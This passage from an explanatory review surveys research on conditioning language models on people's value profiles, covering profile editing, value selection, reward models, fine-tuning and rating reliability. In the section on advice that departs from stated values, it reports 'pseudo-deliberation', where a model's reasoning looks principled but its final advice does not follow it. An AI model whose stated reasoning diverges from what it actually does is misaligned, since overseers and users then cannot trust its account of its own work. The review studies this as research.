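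Their main reply is that people can read a profile and change it, which they can't do with the long lists of numbers that most recommendation systems use to represent users. Ana could replace "dislikes confrontation" with "cares about her friends' feelings". The researchers would also like people to write their own profiles from the start, for example through an interview, so that they decide what to reveal. How reliably a general-purpose model would then follow the edited profile is a question about following instructions.

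They compare this kind of editing to *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their particular judgments and general principles until the two fit. Here, the ratings are the judgments and the profile is a first draft of the principles. Ana might read that she dislikes confrontation, decide that this isn't a good reason to lie, and change her mind about the lie instead of editing the profile. The researchers also argue, on grounds of fairness, that it may be more justifiable to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by a group they never chose to join, because people can to some extent choose their values but not where they are born.

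A profile meant to predict Ben's answers should include his irritability if it affects his ratings, but one meant to represent what he stands for should leave it out, and will probably predict him less well as a result. Editing a profile helps it represent what he stands for but may make it less predictive, so a drop in predictive accuracy after an edit would not show that the edit was a mistake. A website that wants to hide comments Ben would find offensive has some reason to prefer the predictive profile. A system that acts on his behalf, say by voting in a simulated panel, should use the one he endorses.

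Sorensen and colleagues leave to future work how well people feel their profiles represent them. Asking people directly would not be enough, because they readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. "Values honesty and integrity", a line from one of the published profiles, would suit almost anyone. A better study would show each person their own profile and a stranger's, unlabelled, and ask them to pick their own. Participants could then mark the lines that are wrong, and researchers could check whether removing those lines makes the predictions better or worse. If people reject lines that still predict their ratings, either the lines describe habits they don't recognise in themselves, or the decoder has found a pattern that has little to do with what they value.

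## Whether a model's answers follow the values it is given

Editing a profile is worthwhile only if it changes the answers of a model that reads it. *Conditioning* a model on values means giving it a concrete case and a value description, or several values in order of priority, and expecting an answer that fits those values. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that he puts honesty before kindness, and asks what to say to a friend whose novel bored him. An answer that follows his values would help him tell her the truth. If Ana asks the same question but puts her friends' feelings first, she should get different advice.

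Kaleido lists honesty and kindness as relevant for anyone in this situation, whereas conditioning has to reflect how much each matters to Ben. Conditioning is also different from applying a model's default priorities, such as the low priority that GPT-5.2 gave to autonomy in the clinical study. A model that favours kindness by default can still write the frank answer Ben wants, but if a model already favours frankness, it may please him without using his instruction.

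If the model tells Ben to praise the novel, it may have failed to recognise that honesty is at stake. It may have recognised this but given kindness more weight than honesty, against his instructions. Or it may have concluded that he should be honest but failed to act on that conclusion in its reply. All three failures could produce the same reply, so a test needs more than the reply to tell which one occurred.

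### Selecting the values that bear on the question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built a system that selects which of a person's values bear on a given question, since most do not. They used survey data from 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire measuring 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. Each person's scores are relative to their own average, so a negative score marks a value of below-average importance to that person. From these respondents, they chose 152 whose scores differed as much as possible.

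For each question, a language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

score = importance to the person × relevance to the question

and gives the two highest-scoring values to the model that writes the answer, along with up to two relevant values to play down. Suppose a woman asks whether to take over her father's farm or move to the city. With invented numbers:

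| Value | Importance to her | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Benevolence | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Security | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Tradition | −0.8 | 1 | −0.80 |

The model would write advice that stresses self-direction and benevolence and plays down tradition and security. Unlike Kaleido's decision rule, this formula includes how much each value matters to the person but not its valence, so the answering model must infer that tradition favours the farm. Read literally, the formula also gives every irrelevant value a score of 0, which is higher than any negative score, so someone who cares little about all the relevant values would get advice based on irrelevant ones.

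Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using the selected values to answer requests for advice. A language model had written the requests, and each one sets two values against each other. One method names the values in the prompt, another uses activation steering, and a third uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply in a pair, here the one that expresses a given value. The researchers trained a small add-on set of parameters for each value and left the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged.

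GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value, from 1 to 6. The match in the table is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's own priorities. GPT-4o rated the logic of the replies from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Match with the person's priorities | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics, ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
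| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| DPO alone | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Selected values and steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and DPO | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Selecting two values worked better than supplying all 19, and the same held for a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.35 against 0.21). A model given the full list has to recognise which values matter and weigh them, while the selection does both in advance. The difference therefore suggests that models have trouble with recognition or weighing. The wording may also contribute, because only the shorter prompt named values to play down, and removing that part weakened the match.

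The same relevance ratings determine which values the model should express and which values count towards its score, so the test cannot detect when the ratings omit a relevant value. If they omit one that matters in the farm question, the reply will probably neglect it and the score will not fall.

People noticed much less change than the correlations suggest. When 51 participants rated replies written with and without the selected values in the prompt, ratings of the targeted values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on the six-point scale, although the corresponding correlation nearly tripled. Both results can hold because small changes can reorder values with similar ratings. Participants did not rate the values expressed in replies from the stronger methods, and readers might notice more change in those.

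The match was weakest for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the cautious, considerate manner that models acquire in training. If so, the models had trouble acting on the value rather than identifying it, since the prompt had already named it.

### Reward models and long profiles

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which scores candidate replies. If a reward model disregards a user's stated values, language models trained with it would learn to do the same. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models choose the reply that fits a given user. The study created 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and concise or verbose. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to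 24 questions, and the replies in each pair differed in the values or style they reflected.

Given a user's full profile, with about 200 statements of value and four of style, the best of six models chose correctly no more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given those statements. But this filtering also meant the pairs were known to be solvable, so the drop in accuracy with the full profile shows that the longer profile made them harder.

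Much of the trouble seems to be that models don't recognize which of the given values are relevant. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before choosing raised its accuracy by five to six points when the profile included values. In one case, the profile contained statements about traditional upbringing, along with one that God was unimportant in the user's life. After reasoning, the model picked out the statement about God and switched from a reply that affirmed faith to one that acknowledged secular alternatives.

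How a model weighs values against other preferences also affects its answers. When one reply fitted the user's values and the other fitted their preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favoured style when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the greater length of the value section doesn't explain the preference. The user had not indicated which mattered more, so choosing style showed the models' default weighting and didn't violate an instruction. Accuracy improved when the prompt gave the correct priority.

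### Training a value into a model

Training can also change a model's priorities for every user. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, did this using only questionnaire answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, such as "I am always eager to set high standards", and put them into differently worded survey questions to make 16,000 examples. For each example, they recorded the rating from 1 to 6 that the model gave before fine-tuning. They then changed the ratings for one value to 1, left the others unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They trained a control model in the same way on the original ratings.

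The training worked on the survey. On statements the models had not seen, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. To test whether judgments also changed, Nie and colleagues used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the narrator has just escaped debt and refuses a friend a large loan. Someone who values security highly should find the refusal reasonable, and someone who cares little about it should be more inclined to blame the narrator. GPT-4o assigned these expected directions, and two people who checked 290 of them gave them an average reasonableness rating of 4.4 out of 5.

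The measure is

gain = Σ w × (p_trained − p_control)

where the sum runs over the three possible verdicts and *p* is the probability of each. The weight *w* is +1 for the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and 0.5 for the remaining one. If the probability of "not in the wrong" falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in the loan case and "in the wrong" rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the gain is 0.20, or 20%. A ten-point move between opposite verdicts thus counts as 20%, so readers should halve the following figures to get a rough idea of how many points moved.

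| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Answers to a questionnaire can therefore shift judgments of stories that look nothing like one, though the average shift is modest and varies by model. Part of the shift could come from a general change in how readily a model blames narrators. Testing the model trained to care less about security on posts about other values would help rule that out.

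The conformity result is puzzling because all three models moved slightly the wrong way, even though the survey training had lowered their ratings of conformity. Nie and colleagues noticed that 75% of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "respect", and had GPT-4o rewrite them to describe active behaviour. The gains then became positive (3.6, 2.8 and 2.0). Rewriting statements about other values in the opposite direction reduced the gains for those values, and for universalism in Qwen3 it turned a gain of 14.6 into a loss of 11.8.

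The wording of a value description can matter as much as which value it names. The conformity result also shows that a model can recognise a value in a survey but still judge cases as it did before. However, the experiment could not distinguish between a model that failed to recognise conformity in the posts and one that recognised it but gave it the same weight as before. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some statements when it rewrote them.

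DPO and activation steering barely changed the verdicts in Nie and colleagues' study, although both methods worked for Poole and Jahanbakhsh. The most likely reason is the training material. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used advice and then tested advice, while Nie and colleagues used survey statements and then tested verdicts. The two studies also had different goals, and a reply can mention tradition more often without reaching a different conclusion.

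The researchers also tested the trained models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that reward players for reaching goals. Giving achievement a lower priority reduced all three models' game scores by 3 to 10 points. Giving power a lower priority raised one model's score and lowered the other two. In the games, power includes harmful control over others, whereas the survey statements mostly described legitimate influence and reputation, so the models had learned to devalue something slightly different from what the games measure.

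### Learning from examples instead of descriptions

Ben may find it easier to give a few of his past judgments than to describe his values. A language model can often pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Sorensen reports that ordinary instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models worse at this when the judgments are subjective. Models that have only learned to predict text are better at it, but they follow instructions poorly, which makes them harder to use.

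Spectrum Tuning trains models on the Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 40 datasets converted to one format. Each task requires the model to infer from the prompt how the answers are produced and then generate more of the same kind. Many of these tasks have no single right answer. Predicting someone's ratings of jokes would be a typical case, because the ratings depend on the person. The training improved both instruction-following and the ability to adopt different people's judgments, and the tuned models gave more varied answers where many answers are valid.

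Sorensen built on this method with OptICL, a system that uses in-context learning to steer a model to one individual, and describes its predictions of individual subjective judgments as the best to date. One reason to use examples is that raw ratings also predicted people's answers better than value profiles did. The drawback is that examples don't identify the values behind a person's answers. If the model wrongly predicts that Ben will praise a friend's novel, the setup doesn't show whether it missed his concern for honesty or gave it too little weight, and Ben has no written description of his values to correct.

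### One value at a time, and several at once

Current models follow a single, forcefully stated value very well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, put 1,440 questions to each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The questions involve pairs of conflicting values from Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In one question, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. The researchers asked each model for a neutral decision, then for a security official's view, then for a civil-rights activist's view.

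GPT-4o rated how strongly the replies expressed each value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when arguing for it, least strongly when arguing against it, and in between when it had no side. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 trials, including those for hedonism, which GPT-5.2 otherwise ranked last.

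These results make it unlikely that recent models fail for lack of understanding, at least with Schwartz's broad values. But a model told to treat one value as its supreme principle has nothing to weigh it against. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon et al., 2026) set a harder task by assigning values strengths from −2 (strongly rejects the value) to +2 (strongly holds it). The answers of Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Both models could express these values, so the limit is in following an instruction to reject them, a limit their developers may well have intended.

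When models were given five values at once, at strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the +2 value dominated their answers, and they mostly played down the negative values instead of opposing them. The models seem to have weighed the values poorly, since their answers lost most of the gradation in the instructions. But some combinations may have been impossible to follow. Universalism and benevolence, for example, are adjacent on Schwartz's circle of values, and few people could write a convincing reply that shows deep concern for everyone's welfare while strongly rejecting care for friends.

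Zhang and colleagues also distinguish complying with a value from endorsing it. When they invited models to speak in favour of power and conformity, the average replies were still very slightly critical (−0.06 and −0.11 on a scale from −2 to +2). When invited to criticise self-direction and universalism, the models on average defended them. The researchers conclude that a model may act on a value it does not endorse. The scores support the narrower claim that models add reservations to some values whatever the prompt. Ben wants frank advice, so the reservations matter to him only if they make the advice less frank.

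The models' priorities also shifted when the prompt did not ask for a particular value. All ten models gave more priority to benevolence and tradition in concrete conflicts than in their questionnaire answers, and nine gave less to conformity. When the prompt demanded an immediate choice and warned of systemic failure, all ten gave more priority to security and less to hedonism. It is unclear from this design whether the models weighed security more heavily or reasonably judged it more relevant in an emergency.

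### Advice that departs from stated values

A model can also state the values itself, so that researchers can compare what it recommends in principle with what it writes. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each, a model said whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice twice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps. Other models labelled the values in the advice, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's stated ones, using an average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The table covers 500 of the requests.

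| Model | Direct advice | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

Reasoning made three models' advice match their stated values less closely, but made Gemini 3 Flash's match more closely. Rakshit and colleagues use the term *pseudo-deliberation* for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the answer into line with the stated values. The effect is small. On all the requests, GPT-4o's direct advice differed from its stated values by a total of 3.4 steps across the ten values, where one step is the difference between "encourage" and "neutral". After reasoning, the total was 3.6.

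The low overall scores do not show that models ignore their own values, because a short piece of advice can't express ten values and the scoring counts any value it leaves out as neutral. The score also averages F1 across the three labels, which penalises values that get the same label nearly every time. Suppose a model encourages benevolence in 98 of 100 cases and is neutral in two, and its advice also encourages it in 98 but is neutral in a different two. The labels agree in 96 cases, yet the score is only about 0.33, because the F1 for "neutral" and "discourage" is zero. This may be why benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o almost always favoured, scored close to chance.

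The researchers compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its final advice to find where values got lost. Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism usually carried over. They attribute this to the model failing to express values it had recognised, perhaps because training favours socially acceptable replies. This may be right, but the measure counts a value as present in the reasoning even if the model considered and rejected it. If GPT-4o noted that a promotion would bring status and then decided that status shouldn't matter here, leaving it out of the advice would be reasonable.

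Attempts at repair give better evidence about whether a model acts on the values it is given. In one, a second model compared the finished advice with the stated values and rewrote it, which raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.54, and to 0.58 after another round. Repairing the reasoning instead left the score at 0.43 to 0.44. Since corrected reasoning did little to improve the advice, the model seems not to carry its reasoning fully into its advice. The same kind of labelling guided the rewriting and scored it, which favours the method, but people who compared the versions blind also preferred the rewritten advice about two times in three, excluding ties.

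### Measuring how strongly a text expresses a value

Most of these results depend on a language model's estimate of how strongly a text expresses a value. To test how stable such estimates are, Kim and colleagues had several models rate 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value from −10 (strongly opposes) to +10 (strongly supports). For 48% of the items, the models disagreed about whether the score was positive or negative. Rewording the question changed a rating by 3.6 points on average.

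They propose ranking texts instead, because models agree more about which of two texts expresses a value more strongly. To score a reply, a judge model puts it in order with five reference texts whose scores are already known, and repeats this three times with different references. If the reply lands above texts at −8, −4 and 0 and below texts at +4 and +8, its score should lie between 0 and 4. A formula called the Plackett–Luce model makes this exact. For two texts it becomes

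P(A ranks above B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two texts. Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The system finds the strength that makes the observed rankings most probable and converts it to the scale from −10 to +10.

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which models disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
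| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which text is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking is better on every measure, but it seems to improve stability more than accuracy. Part of the stability may come from combining many comparisons into each score, and averaging enough ordinary ratings would also make them more stable. Even with ranking, models disagree about the sign of more than a quarter of the items.

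Unstable ratings affect some conclusions more than others. If one judge rates every reply, its quirks affect replies written both with and without a stated value, so a difference between them can still be informative. Zhang and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's ratings against a second model and three people, and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.80. The risk is greater for claims about which values a model prioritizes, because these compare ratings of different values. A judge that finds benevolence in every reply will rank it near the top for every model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rank correlations also depend on such comparisons.

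Ranking texts does not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues estimate each value separately and warn that the scores have no common scale across values, so a reply that scores 5 for tradition and 4 for benevolence may not express tradition more strongly. To determine which value is stronger, judges would have to compare the two within the same reply, and people could check those comparisons directly.

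Another option is to compare a model's answers with people's answers. Kim and colleagues built numerical value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA survey data, and asked three models to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy was between 55.7% and 59.1% with the profiles, and between 51.2% and 56.8% when the prompt named only the group. The gain of two to five points is small, but the test didn't need a model judge to score the final answers.
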